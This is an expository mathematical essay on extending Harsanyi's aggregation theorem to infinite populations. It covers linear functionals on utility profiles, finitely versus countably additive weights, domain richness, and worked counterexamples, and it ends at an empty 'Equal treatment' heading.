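# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem for infinitely many individuals, and whether finitely additive weights give a well-defined compromise

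## Harsanyi's theorem and the case of infinitely many individuals

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics about how a group should rank its options when its members disagree. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955. Suppose that each member has consistent preferences over risky options, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Then the group's ranking must follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi took this as an argument for utilitarianism, but the mathematics applies to any collection of parties with preferences. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) lists among the theorem's possible uses a family deciding for its members, a person deciding for their future selves, and alien species agreeing to pursue common goals.

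Harsanyi's theorem assumes a finite group, but some groups are infinite. Economists who study fairness between generations often model the future as an endless sequence of generations, each with its own utility function. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, call this the most obvious reason to want an infinite version of the theorem. Another reason is acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot interact, each acting on the expectation that similar reasoners elsewhere do the same. A large enough universe could contain infinitely many possible trading partners, and the terms of trade would have to be some compromise among all their utilities.

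If an infinite group ranks its options consistently and respects its members' unanimous preferences, does its ranking still come from a set of weights on their utilities? If so, do those weights determine a single compromise? In both the finite and infinite cases, an individual is any party whose utility enters the compromise, whether a person, a generation, a civilisation or a possible trading partner. The compromise utility function is the utility function that ranks options for the whole group.

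### Utility and lotteries

An option may be a sure outcome or a lottery, meaning a list of outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an individual whose preferences over lotteries obey four axioms ranks them by expected utility. That is, each outcome can be assigned a number so that the individual prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average of those numbers. Completeness requires the individual to prefer one of any two lotteries or rank them equally. Transitivity rules out cycles. Continuity means that if y ranks between x and z, some mixture of x and z is as good as y. Independence means that mixing each of two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't change how the individual ranks the two.

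An individual's utilities come from their own attitude to risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give an example in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Someone likes bananas most, strawberries less and coconuts least. Bananas are assigned utility 1 and coconuts 0. The person is then offered a choice between a strawberry and a gamble that yields either a banana or a coconut. The utility of a strawberry is the probability of a banana at which the person is indifferent between the two. If that probability is 50 per cent, strawberries have utility 0.5; if it is 10 per cent, they have utility 0.1.

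The choice of bananas and coconuts as endpoints was arbitrary. Choosing other endpoints turns every utility u into αu + β, for fixed α > 0 and β, and the new numbers represent the same preferences. So the scale and zero point of von Neumann-Morgenstern utility are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. We can say that one individual's step from coconut to strawberry is half their step from coconut to banana, but we can't yet say that one person's step is larger than another's.

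### The Pareto conditions and the finite theorem

Three conditions, each named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, connect the individuals' preferences with the compromise. They apply to lotteries as well as to outcomes that are certain.

- Pareto indifference: if every individual is indifferent between x and y, the compromise ranks x and y equal.
- Pareto weak preference: if every individual likes x at least as much as y, the compromise ranks x at least as high as y.
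- Strong Pareto: Pareto weak preference holds, and in addition the compromise ranks x strictly above y as soon as one individual strictly prefers x and nobody objects.

Take n individuals with utility functions u₁, …, uₙ, and let the compromise also obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, with utility function u₀. The theorem concerns the formula

u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b,

where the a's are weights and b is a constant with no effect on the ranking. If Pareto indifference holds, there are real numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b that make the formula true for every option. If Pareto weak preference holds, one can choose weights that are all nonnegative. If strong Pareto holds, one can choose weights that are all positive.

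Strong Pareto guarantees that some set of positive weights exists, but other sets, including some with negative weights, may yield the same ranking. For example, if two individuals have the same utility function u and the compromise is 2u, weights of 1 and 1 reproduce it, but so do 3 and −1. The weights are unique when the individuals' outcomes vary independently of one another. In that case, for each individual i, some pair of options differs for i alone, and aᵢ is the compromise's gain on that pair divided by i's gain.

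Harsanyi used Pareto indifference in 1955 and, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report, suggested the strong version in a footnote. Pareto indifference is a weak condition. Hänni points out that a compromise equal to minus the sum of everyone's utilities satisfies it, even though that compromise always picks the option with the lowest total utility. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, write that the 1955 proof contains a mistake, which prompted a series of later proofs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the proof rests on an unstated assumption, roughly that one can freely recombine different people's outcomes. The theorem does not need that assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique.

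The finite theorem also holds approximately when a group respects unanimity only approximately. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, relaxes Pareto weak preference so that when everyone likes one option at least as much as another, the compromise may still score it up to ε lower. He proves that the compromise utility function then lies within ε/2 of a weighted sum with nonnegative weights.

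### An example with three options

Individual 1 values options a, b and c at 1, 0 and 0.6. Individual 2 values them at 0, 1 and 0.6. An even lottery over a and b is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer c. One possible compromise scores a, b and c at 1, 1 and 0.9.

| Option | Individual 1 | Individual 2 | Compromise | Sum with weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
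| c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Even lottery over a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

This compromise ranks the lottery above c, although both individuals prefer c. No weighted sum with positive weights can do that, because with weights w₁ and w₂ the lottery scores 0.5(w₁ + w₂) and c scores 0.6(w₁ + w₂), which is higher whenever w₁ + w₂ > 0.

The fault in the compromise appears only when lotteries are compared. In the compromise column, each individual has one favourite with the top score, and c scores slightly lower.

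The compromise does satisfy Pareto indifference, because no two different lotteries over a, b and c give both individuals the same pair of utilities. It must therefore have real weights, and solving the three equations gives a weight of −0.5 for each individual and a constant of 1.5. (For c, −0.3 − 0.3 + 1.5 = 0.9.) Adding an option d, worth 0.4 to each individual, shows the effect of the negative weights. Both individuals are indifferent between an even lottery over a and b and an even lottery over c and d, so by Pareto indifference the compromise must give the two lotteries the same score. Its score for d is therefore 1 + 1 − 0.9 = 1.1, which ranks d above c although d is worse for both individuals.

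Hänni's proof that Pareto weak preference permits nonnegative weights generalises this example. If there are finitely many outcomes and no nonnegative weights reproduce the compromise, then a standard theorem on separating convex sets gives a shift of probability between outcomes that makes no individual worse off but lowers the compromise score. In the example, the shift moves equal amounts of probability from a and b to c.

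Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the rules of probability to explain why overall value should be a sum of individual values, rather than a product or a minimum. Suppose Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries and neither cares for coconuts. One lottery gives both of them their favourite fruit on heads and coconuts on tails. Another gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Each person has an even chance of their favourite fruit in both lotteries, so Pareto indifference ranks the lotteries equal. If the outcome where both get coconuts has value zero, the value of pleasing both must equal the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone.

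Critics of the theorem can dispute this step. Under one lottery Ann and Bob always fare alike, and under the other one of them always loses out, so someone who cares about equality of outcomes may refuse to rank the two lotteries equally. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention writers who accept the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain but reject it for lotteries, and others who reject the independence axiom. Someone who takes either position has no reason to expect a weighted sum, however many individuals there are.

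### The proof, and the step that fails

McCarthy and colleagues derive the result for Pareto indifference from elementary linear algebra. For n individuals, the argument has four steps. The profile of x, written f(x), is the list (u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)) of everyone's utilities.

First, the compromise utility u₀(x) depends only on the profile f(x). If f(x) = f(y), every individual is indifferent between x and y, so Pareto indifference gives u₀(x) = u₀(y).

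Step 2: the compromise is linear on differences between profiles. For any options x and y and any positive number t, assign to the list t(f(x) − f(y)) the number t(u₀(x) − u₀(y)). Call this assignment L. One list might arise in two ways, as t(f(x) − f(y)) and as s(f(z) − f(w)), and L must give it the same number both times. Moving the negative terms across gives

t·f(x) + s·f(w) = s·f(z) + t·f(y).

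Dividing by s + t makes the left side the profile of a lottery that yields x with probability t/(s + t) and w otherwise, and the right side the profile of a lottery that yields z with probability s/(s + t) and y otherwise. By step 1, the two lotteries have the same compromise score. Since u₀ is an expected utility, t(u₀(x) − u₀(y)) = s(u₀(z) − u₀(w)), as required. Mixing lotteries in the same way shows that the sum of two such lists is again such a list, and that L of the sum is the sum of the L's. Swapping x and y covers negative multiples. So L is a linear function on the span of the profile differences, that is, on everything built from them by adding and scaling.

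The third step extends L to all lists of n numbers. The span may be only part of this space, as when two individuals have identical utilities and so produce only differences of the form (r, r). We enlarge a basis of the span to a basis of the whole space and give L any values on the added vectors. This free choice is why the weights may not be unique.

Step 4: a linear function of a list of n numbers is a weighted sum. Let e₁ be the list with 1 in the first place and 0 elsewhere, e₂ the list with 1 in the second place, and so on. Any list (r₁, …, rₙ) equals r₁e₁ + … + rₙeₙ, so linearity gives

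L(r₁, …, rₙ) = r₁L(e₁) + … + rₙL(eₙ).

The weight of individual i is aᵢ = L(eᵢ). If b makes the formula hold for one option, the formula holds for every option.

The first three steps still work with infinitely many individuals, so a form of the theorem survives, but step 4 fails. Linearity covers only finite sums, and the list (1, 1, 1, …) is not a finite sum of multiples of the eᵢ. The values L(eᵢ) therefore do not determine the value of L when everyone gains one unit. For example, the function L that assigns each convergent list its limit is linear. It gives 0 to every eᵢ, since a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere tends to 0, and it gives 1 to (1, 1, 1, …). L is therefore a nonzero function whose individual weights are all zero.

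### Two kinds of weights

In such a case, a weight for each set of individuals can replace a list of weights. Number the individuals 1, 2, 3, … and let m(S) be the weight of the set S. Weights are finitely additive if the weight of a union of finitely many disjoint sets is the sum of their weights. They are countably additive if this also holds for a countable infinity of disjoint sets, so that the weight of any countable set is the sum of the weights of its members. For example, weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for individuals 1, 2, 3 and onwards are countably additive. They total 1, and the even-numbered individuals together have weight 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. An ordinary weighted sum works here as it does for a finite group, but it favours individuals with low numbers.

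The natural density of a set of individuals is the limit, if it exists, of the share of the first n individuals who belong to the set. Each single individual has density 0, because one individual makes up only 1/n of the first n. Densities add up over finitely many disjoint sets. For example, the even-numbered and odd-numbered individuals have density 1/2 each, and the whole population has density 1. Densities do not add up over infinitely many disjoint sets, because the whole population has density 1 while each of its members has density 0. Such weights are purely finitely additive, which on a countable population means that they have a positive total but give zero to every individual.

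The compromise gain is the average of individual gains under these weights. If a change brings each even-numbered individual 3 units and each odd-numbered individual 1 unit, the compromise gain is 3 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 2. If a change brings individual 7 a thousand units and affects nobody else, the compromise gain is 0 because individual 7 has weight 0. This satisfies Pareto weak preference but violates strong Pareto.

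Natural density does not give a weight to every set. For example, the set of individuals numbered 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31, 64 to 127, and so on has no natural density, because its share of the first n individuals keeps oscillating between about one third and two thirds as n grows. Assigning a weight to every set therefore requires extending natural density, and the definition of density does not determine which extension to use.

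### Comparing utilities and choosing weights

Even for two people, the theorem does not determine the weights. Each individual's utility scale is arbitrary, so multiplying individual 2's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged, as Nascimento observes for the general case. We therefore cannot tell from weights of 1 and 2 who counts for more without a common unit of utility. In the three-option example, a and b tie when we add the utilities. If we double individual 2's utilities and keep both weights at 1, b beats a by 2 to 1, although neither individual's preferences have changed.

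Sen and Weymark doubted that utilitarianism follows from the theorem, because nothing in it connects von Neumann-Morgenstern utility with well-being. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning beforehand, and that Harsanyi went as far towards utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask.

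Further assumptions can determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk assume that one can compare levels of well-being between people, and add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. Everyone then has the same utility function, up to a constant, with the same weight. Peitler and Schlag do not use such comparisons. They set each individual's worst alternative to 0 and best to 1, and derive equal weights from a set of axioms that includes anonymity, under which exchanging the individuals' preferences does not change the ranking. Their result depends on which alternatives count in finding the worst and the best. Under one version of their axioms, only the options on the menu count. Under another, all the options possible in the setting count. The two versions can rank the same pair of options differently.

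Both approaches give equal weights for a finite group. If n individuals have equal weights that sum to 1, each weight is 1/n, which tends to zero as n grows. If everyone in an infinite population instead has the same fixed positive weight, the weighted sum of gains is infinite when everyone gains one unit.

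## What the theorem still proves when the population is infinite

For a finite group, respect for unanimous preferences leads to a list of weights. For a group of any size it leads to something more general, a linear function of the whole profile:

u₀(x) = L(f(x)) + b.

Here f(x) is the profile of x, L is a linear function and b is a constant, as in the finite proof. *Harsanyi's utilitarianism theorems* (Zhou, 1997) proves that the compromise utility function has this form exactly when Pareto indifference holds. It also proves that L can be nonnegative exactly when Pareto weak preference holds, where nonnegative means that L never gives a negative number to a list without negative entries. Under further regularity conditions, L is an integral, the counterpart of a weighted sum for infinitely many individuals.

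A list of numbers is realised if it is a positive multiple of the difference between two options' profiles. The first two steps of the finite proof define L on the realised lists. If a realised list t(f(x) − f(y)) has no negative entries, every individual likes x at least as much as y. Pareto weak preference then gives u₀(x) ≥ u₀(y), so L is nonnegative on the list. Under strong Pareto, L is positive on the list if at least one entry is positive. The same steps in reverse show that if L is nonnegative on every realised list without negative entries, the compromise obeys Pareto weak preference.

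### Changes that affect infinitely many individuals

In an infinite group, the weights of single individuals determine the compromise L only for changes that affect finitely many individuals. Suppose the individuals are numbered 1, 2, 3, … and each option's utilities converge as the numbers grow. One compromise gives the individuals weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Another adds the limit of the utilities to the same weighted sum. Both satisfy strong Pareto, and they agree on every change that affects finitely many individuals, because such a change does not alter the limit.

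The two compromises rank the outcomes differently when individual 1 loses 2 units and everyone else gains 1. The weighted sum changes by −1 + 1/2 = −1/2, so the change is worse under the first compromise. The limit rises by 1, which raises the second compromise by 1/2, so the change is better under the second.

A third compromise takes the weighted sum and subtracts twice the limit. Each individual still has a positive weight, and the score rises whenever a change benefits finitely many individuals and leaves everyone else unaffected. But if everyone gains one unit, the score changes by 1 − 2 = −1. McCarthy and colleagues state that if L is nonnegative, so is every individual's weight, but that the converse can fail on an infinite population. Pareto weak preference therefore has to cover changes that affect infinitely many individuals.

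Some of the additive structure survives. Suppose we extend L to all lists by the free choice in the third step of the finite proof, and divide the population into groups J and K. Every list is the sum of a list that is zero outside J and a list that is zero outside K, so the compromise gain is a contribution from J plus a contribution from K. If J is finite, its contribution is an ordinary weighted sum. If a change leaves everyone in K unaffected, K contributes nothing, however well or badly off they are. The gain splits in the same way across any finite number of groups, but this can fail for infinitely many. When everyone gains one unit, the second compromise gains 2, although the individual contributions add up to only 1.

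McCarthy and colleagues also describe a case in which the full sum still works. In this case, each option gives only finitely many individuals any chance of existing, though these may differ between options, and anyone certain not to exist under either of two options is indifferent between them. If everyone's utility for nonexistence is set to 0, every profile has only finitely many nonzero entries, so L is an ordinary weighted sum. This case does not cover fairness between infinitely many generations if each option lets infinitely many of them exist.

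### Lists that no pair of options produces

So far L has to be nonnegative only on realised nonnegative lists, whereas the finite theorem allows an L that is nonnegative on every nonnegative list. McCarthy and colleagues prove that L has this stronger property under Pareto weak preference if every list of numbers is realised, a condition they call domain richness. Given domain richness, L and b are also unique, and under strong Pareto L is positive on every nonnegative list with a positive entry.

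For a finite group, domain richness means that the individuals' utilities can vary independently. For an infinite group it requires much more. Suppose an option can give each individual any utility between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The list (1, 2, 3, …) is still not realised, because no entry in t times a difference between two profiles exceeds t. Changing the utility scales does not help, because if individual n's utilities span a range of rₙ, the list whose nth entry is n times rₙ is not realised either. Domain richness therefore fails whenever infinitely many individuals have bounded utilities.

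When domain richness holds, a compromise with real-valued utility that obeys Pareto weak preference gives positive weight to only finitely many individuals. If infinitely many had positive weight, we could choose a list in which each of them gains 1 divided by their weight and everyone else gains nothing. Any n of them would contribute a total of n, so L of the list would be at least n for every n, which is impossible for a real number.

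Let M be the compromise L minus the weighted sum over the finitely many individuals with positive weight. M is nonnegative and does not change when finitely many individuals' entries change. Suppose M(v) > 0 for some nonnegative list v, and let w be the list whose nth entry is n times that of v. For every k, w is at least k times v in all but finitely many entries, so M(w) is at least k·M(v). This is impossible because M(w) is finite. So M is zero, and the compromise is a weighted sum over finitely many individuals. It gives everyone else no weight, contrary to strong Pareto.

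According to McCarthy and colleagues, Zhou asked whether the result for Pareto weak preference holds without domain richness, and showed that it does under some additional assumptions. McCarthy and colleagues show that it does not hold in general. One of their counterexamples uses infinitesimal weights, and the other has two individuals and a compromise that leaves options unranked. A simpler counterexample uses utilities between 0 and 1 and the ordinary weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This compromise satisfies strong Pareto, but L has no nonnegative extension to all lists. Each individual contributes 1 in the list (2, 4, 8, …), so the value of L there would have to be greater than any n.

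Without domain richness, we cannot in general have both a real-valued utility for the compromise and an L that is nonnegative on all lists. *Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) presents two ways to proceed. We can keep the real-valued utility and accept that L is nonnegative only on realised lists, or we can make L nonnegative on all lists and let its values lie outside the real numbers.

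The second route ranks a list at or above zero if it equals a realised list that the compromise scores at zero or more, plus a list with no negative entries. It ranks one list at or above another if the first minus the second ranks at or above zero, and it gives two lists the same value if each ranks at or above the other. The ranking of the actual options does not change. In the example, (2, 4, 8, …) now has a value, which is greater than every real number. Other lists may be impossible to compare.

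This version of the theorem needs neither continuity nor completeness. When preferences are incomplete (as in Danan, Gajdos and Tallon 2015, *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*), McCarthy and colleagues add a fourth Pareto condition for individuals who cannot rank two options. If all the conditions hold, they can place everyone's utilities and the compromise's in a single space of values, with a linear map that agrees with ordinary addition whenever only finitely many utilities are nonzero.

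### Weights from a common improvement

To turn a linear function on realised lists into a set of weights, we can use a common improvement, which is a pair of options x₀ and x₁ such that every individual strictly prefers x₁. Since each individual's utility scale is arbitrary, we can choose the scales so that moving from x₀ to x₁ raises everyone's utility by exactly 1. Assume also that, on these scales, each option's utilities have a bound that holds for all individuals. Every realised list is then bounded, and the constant list (1, 1, 1, …) is one of them.

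Under Pareto weak preference, L is nonnegative on every realised list that has no negative entries. We extend L to all bounded lists by adding one list at a time. Let v be a bounded list that has no value yet. Let p be the least upper bound of L(y) over the lists y ≤ v that already have a value, where y ≤ v means that no entry of y exceeds the corresponding entry of v. Let q be the greatest lower bound of L(z) over the lists z ≥ v that already have a value. Such lists exist on both sides because a large enough constant list lies above v and its negative lies below. If y ≤ v ≤ z, then z − y has no negative entries, so L(y) ≤ L(z). Hence p ≤ q, and we can let L(v) be any number from p to q.

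After this step, L still gives a nonnegative value to every list with no negative entries. Suppose y + tv is such a list, where L(y) was already defined. If t is positive, then −y/t ≤ v, so L(v) ≥ L(−y/t), and therefore L(y) + tL(v) ≥ 0. If t is negative, then v ≤ y/|t|, so L(v) ≤ L(y/|t|), which gives the same inequality. We repeat the step until L is defined on every bounded list, which relies on the axiom of choice.

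The weight of a set S of individuals is now the value of L on the list with 1 for members of S and 0 for everyone else. These weights are nonnegative, and they are finitely additive because the list for a union of two disjoint sets is the sum of their two lists. They also determine L. If a list has only finitely many different entries, then by linearity L of the list is the sum of each entry times the weight of the set of individuals who have it. Rounding each entry of any other bounded list down to a multiple of 1/k changes L by at most 1/k times the total weight, so the sums for the rounded lists converge to L of the original list as k grows. This limit is the integral of the list with respect to the finitely additive weights, and the compromise utility function is the integral of the individuals' utilities plus a constant.

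The total weight, L(1, 1, 1, …), is the gain in the compromise's utility from the common improvement, the move from x₀ to x₁. If it were zero, L would assign zero to every realised list, because each lies between two constant lists, and the compromise would be indifferent between all options. So the compromise either strictly prefers x₁ to x₀ or has no preferences at all. In the first case, we can scale its utility so that the weights total 1.

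This argument shows that weights exist but usually leaves a choice among them. Consider again the options whose utilities converge, with each option's compromise score equal to the limit of its utilities. A convergent list that is nowhere above the list for the even-numbered individuals (0, 1, 0, 1, …) has a limit of at most 0, and one that is nowhere below it has a limit of at least 1. So p = 0 and q = 1, and the even-numbered individuals can have any weight from 0 to 1. All of these weights rank the options the same way, and all give each single individual weight 0.

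The common improvement puts the constant lists among the realised ones, and without it suitable weights may not exist. The upper bound q may also not exist if an option's profile is unbounded. For example, if individual n values some option at n times the common improvement, no constant list lies above that option's profile.

### Weights that form an ordinary integral

In some settings Zhou's integral representation provides countably additive weights. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, restate it for a planner who chooses among lotteries over finitely many policies. The individuals are the points of the interval from 0 to 1, and each policy's utility varies continuously from one individual to the next. There is a common improvement from x₀ to x₁, and we set everyone's utility for x₀ to 0. The planner's utility function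 u then satisfies Pareto weak preference if and only if

u = κ ∫ uᵢ dλ(i),

where κ is a positive number and λ is a countably additive set of weights with total 1. (Strictly, κ must also be allowed to be 0, for a planner who is indifferent between all lotteries.)

One direction is immediate, because an average of nonnegative gains is nonnegative. The other follows from a separation argument like the one for finite groups. We list each individual's utilities, one number per policy, scaled so that x₁ has utility 1. Because the individuals form a closed interval and utilities vary continuously, these lists form a closed and bounded curve. The set C of all weighted averages of points on the curve is also closed and bounded. It does not contain the zero list, because every average has 1 as its entry for x₁. The set of all nonnegative multiples of members of C is therefore closed.

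Suppose the planner's u is not one of these multiples. The separating hyperplane theorem then gives a list d, with one number per policy, for which the sum of products d·uᵢ is at least 0 for every individual but d·u is negative. We can add a multiple of the lottery x₀ to d so that its entries add up to 0. This doesn't change d·u or any d·uᵢ, because x₀ is worth 0 to the planner and every individual. The positive and negative entries of d now have the same total size. Dividing by that size turns the positive entries into a lottery x and the negative entries, with their signs reversed, into a lottery y. Every individual likes x at least as much as y, but the planner ranks y higher, which contradicts Pareto weak preference. So u is a multiple of some average in C.

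Without continuity, the curve of individuals' utilities might lack the point the planner needs. Suppose individual n, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, values policies a, b and c at 0, 1 and 1/n, and the planner values them at 0, 1 and 0. The planner satisfies Pareto weak preference, since the planner's utilities are the limits of the individuals'. Moving from a to b is a common improvement, so finitely additive weights exist. But any countably additive weights with total 1 give c a positive value, while the planner values it at 0. If we place individual n at the point 1/n of the interval, continuity requires another individual at 0 with utilities 0, 1 and 0, and the planner can put all the weight on that individual.

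Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey warn against reading the weights λ as a description of the population. Applied economists usually average utilities over the actual distribution of preferences, μ, but the theorem guarantees only that some λ exists, and λ may be unrelated to μ. For example, a planner who copies individual 0 and ignores everyone else also satisfies Pareto weak preference. With k policies, Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets shows that k − 1 individuals suffice to reproduce any planner who satisfies this condition. So even a planner who averages over the whole population ranks lotteries over four policies as some weighted sum of three individuals' utilities would.

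As in finite groups, the weights depend on the utility scales chosen. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey add that a version of the theorem holds without assuming a common improvement or anything about how utilities vary across individuals, but this version is even further from the usual average.

The theorem can also accommodate a planner who does not follow the usual rules for lotteries. Nascimento (2011), in *Zhou's aggregation theorems with multiple welfare weights*, considers a society that prefers to randomise. It ranks options by a maxmin rule, which scores each option using the least favourable weighting in a set.

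### Groups that respect unanimity only approximately

If a finite group's compromise violates Pareto weak preference by at most ε, it is within ε/2 of a weighted sum with nonnegative weights. Nascimento shows that when the options form a compact set and utilities are continuous, the distance to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation. In the earlier example with three options, the largest violation is 0.1, because the compromise scores the even lottery over a and b 0.1 above c. The nearest weighted sum is therefore 0.05 away. One such sum gives both individuals weight 0 and every option a score of 0.95.

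The bound is uninformative in this case because the compromise's scores differ by at most 0.1, so a constant does as well as any weighted sum. As Nascimento notes, the condition restricts the compromise only if ε is smaller than the range of its utilities.

Nascimento writes that his methods do not appear to extend to infinitely many individuals. His proof uses the minimax theorem to find the best weights, and this step relies on having finitely many utility functions. He suspects that an approximate theorem holds in Zhou's setting under further assumptions, such as compactness of the set of utility functions, but does not prove one.

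For the planner on the interval from 0 to 1, his suspicion is correct. We can show this with a game in which one player chooses nonnegative weights, giving a weighted sum w, and the other chooses two lotteries x and y. The second player's payoff is the amount by which w − u is higher at x than at y. By the minimax theorem, we can reverse the order of play, because the payoff is linear in each choice and the set of pairs of lotteries is compact.

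Suppose the lotteries are chosen first. If some individual prefers y to x, a large enough weight on that individual makes the payoff as low as we like. If nobody does, the best reply is to set all weights to 0, and the payoff is u(y) − u(x), which is at most ε because the planner nearly respects unanimity. So in the original order of play, the first player can choose weights that keep the payoff below any number greater than ε. Very large weights never help, since the second player could answer with x₁ and x₀. We can therefore restrict the weights to a closed and bounded set, where a best choice exists. With the best weights, w − u varies by at most ε, so adding a constant to w brings it within ε/2 of the planner's utility everywhere.

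## Cases where weights do not exist or are all zero

If there is a common improvement and utilities are bounded, a compromise that obeys Pareto weak preference has finitely additive weights. Every individual's weight may still be zero, and without a common improvement the weights may not exist. Both failures can occur with only three or four options.

### Every individual has weight zero

Individuals 1, 2, 3, … and the compromise value the options O, P and Q as follows.

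| | O | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual i | 0 | 1 | 1/i |
| Compromise | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The compromise is the planner from the earlier example with policies a, b and c. The planner's utilities are the limits of the individuals' utilities. Every individual strictly prefers Q to O, but the compromise is indifferent between them. It still satisfies Pareto weak preference, because its gain from any change is the limit of the individuals' gains.

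Suppose that nonnegative, finitely additive weights reproduce this compromise. Moving from O to P gives everyone one unit and raises the compromise by 1, so the total weight is 1. Moving from O to Q gives individual i a gain of 1/i but leaves the compromise unchanged. Individual i contributes 1/i times their weight to that change, and no one contributes a negative amount, so every individual has weight 0.

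Any purely finitely additive weights with total 1 do reproduce the compromise. The first n individuals together have weight 0, and Q is worth less than 1/n to everyone else, so the average value of Q is at most 1/n. This holds for every n, so the average is 0.

If we allow negative weights, two individuals are enough to match the compromise's scores for O, P and Q. Twice individual 2's utility minus individual 1's utility gives 0 for O, 2 − 1 = 1 for P and 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0 for Q. But if we add an option R worth 1 to individual 1 and 0 to everyone else, its score under this formula is −1, which is below O and violates Pareto weak preference. R must score at least 0, because nobody prefers O to R, and at most 0, because nobody prefers R to Q. The compromise must therefore be indifferent to a benefit for individual 1 alone. By the same reasoning, an option worth 1/i to individual i and 0 to everyone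 else must also score 0.

This compromise satisfies the uniform gain condition, which requires it to strictly prefer any change that gives every individual at least the same fixed positive gain. The compromise's gain is the limit of the individuals' gains, so it is at least that fixed amount. But whether the condition holds depends on the utility scales. Multiplying individual i's utilities by i changes nobody's preferences, but it makes Q worth 1 and P worth i to individual i. Moving from O to Q is then a uniform gain, but the compromise is still indifferent between them.

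On the new scales, no finitely additive weights fit. The compromise utility does not change when everyone gains one unit, so the total weight must be 0. Every weighted total is then 0, but P raises the compromise utility by 1. The existence theorem does not apply on these scales because the utilities of P are unbounded.

### No weights on any scale

Adding one individual who objects to an option can mean that no weights exist, whichever scales are chosen. In one example, individual 0 joins individuals 1, 2, 3, …, and there are four options.

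| | O | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual i (i ≥ 1) | 0 | 1 | 1/i | 1/i² |
| Compromise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a change of lottery changes the probabilities of A, B and C by a, b and c. Individual 0 gains −a, individual i gains a + b/i + c/i², and the compromise gains b. If nobody loses, then −a ≥ 0, so a ≤ 0. The other gains tend to a as i grows, so a ≥ 0. Hence a = 0, and b/i + c/i² ≥ 0 for every i. Multiplying by i gives b + c/i ≥ 0, so b ≥ 0 in the limit. The compromise therefore satisfies Pareto weak preference.

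Suppose nonnegative, finitely additive weights reproduced the compromise. Let A′ be the list of gains that agrees with A for individuals 1, 2, 3, … and gives individual 0 nothing. The compromise is indifferent between O and A, so the weighted total of A′ must equal the weighted loss of individual 0, which is some finite number K. For any whole number n, consider the list A′ − 2nB + n²C. Individual 0's entry is 0, and individual i's entry is

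1 − 2n/i + n²/i² = (1 − n/i)²,

which is never negative. The weighted total of the list is K − 2n, because B contributes 1 and C contributes 0. Nonnegative weights therefore require K ≥ 2n for every n, which no finite K satisfies. Changing the utility scales multiplies each entry by a positive number and leaves its sign unchanged, so the argument works on all scales.

Individual 0 would need infinite weight to offset the value everyone else places on A. For large i, individual i values A far more than B, and the compromise values B at 1. Negative weights can again reproduce all four scores, for example with weights of 3, −1 and 4 for individuals 0, 1 and 2.

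No change of lottery makes everyone strictly better off here. Individual 0 gains only if a is negative, and the gains of the others tend to a, so some of them would lose. To see that the lack of a common improvement is what allows this compromise, add an option D that is worth 1 to everyone, and let d be its score. Consider the list

½A + ½D − 2nB + n²C.

Individual 0's entry is −½ + ½ = 0, and individual i's entry is again (1 − n/i)². Dividing the list by a large enough number turns its coefficients into changes in probability, with O taking up the remainder. The resulting change of lottery harms nobody, so Pareto weak preference requires d/2 − 2n ≥ 0. This fails when n > d/4, so the compromise violates Pareto weak preference whatever score we give D.

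Removing individual 0 has a similar effect. A move from B to A would then give individual i a gain of 1 − 1/i, so nobody would lose, but the compromise would lose 1. The compromise satisfies Pareto weak preference only because individual 0 prefers B to A. Zhou assumes regularity conditions to obtain an integral, and this example shows that weights may not exist when we assume only Pareto weak preference and expected utility.

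### Unrestricted utilities

The four options in that example have utilities between −1 and 1, but unbounded utilities lead to a different problem. McCarthy and colleagues' domain richness condition requires that every list of numbers is realised. Under this condition, a real-valued compromise that obeys Pareto weak preference can give weight to only finitely many individuals, so it violates strong Pareto.

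This conclusion requires uncountably many outcomes. With countably many outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, …, we can always choose positive weights for countably many individuals, even if the utilities are unbounded. Let cᵢ be the largest absolute value that individual i's utility takes on the first i outcomes, and give individual i the weight

1/(2ⁱ(1 + cᵢ)).

For the outcome xₖ, each individual i ≥ k contributes at most 1/2ⁱ in absolute value, so the weighted sum converges. Every weight is positive, so the compromise satisfies strong Pareto for all lotteries over finitely many of the outcomes.

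Purely finitely additive weights cannot be adjusted in this way. If one option gives everyone 0, another gives everyone 1, and a third gives individuals 1, 2, 3, and so on, the third must score at least k times the total weight for every k, because the individuals who get less than k from it have weight 0. No finite score can do this unless the total weight is 0.

### Equal treatment

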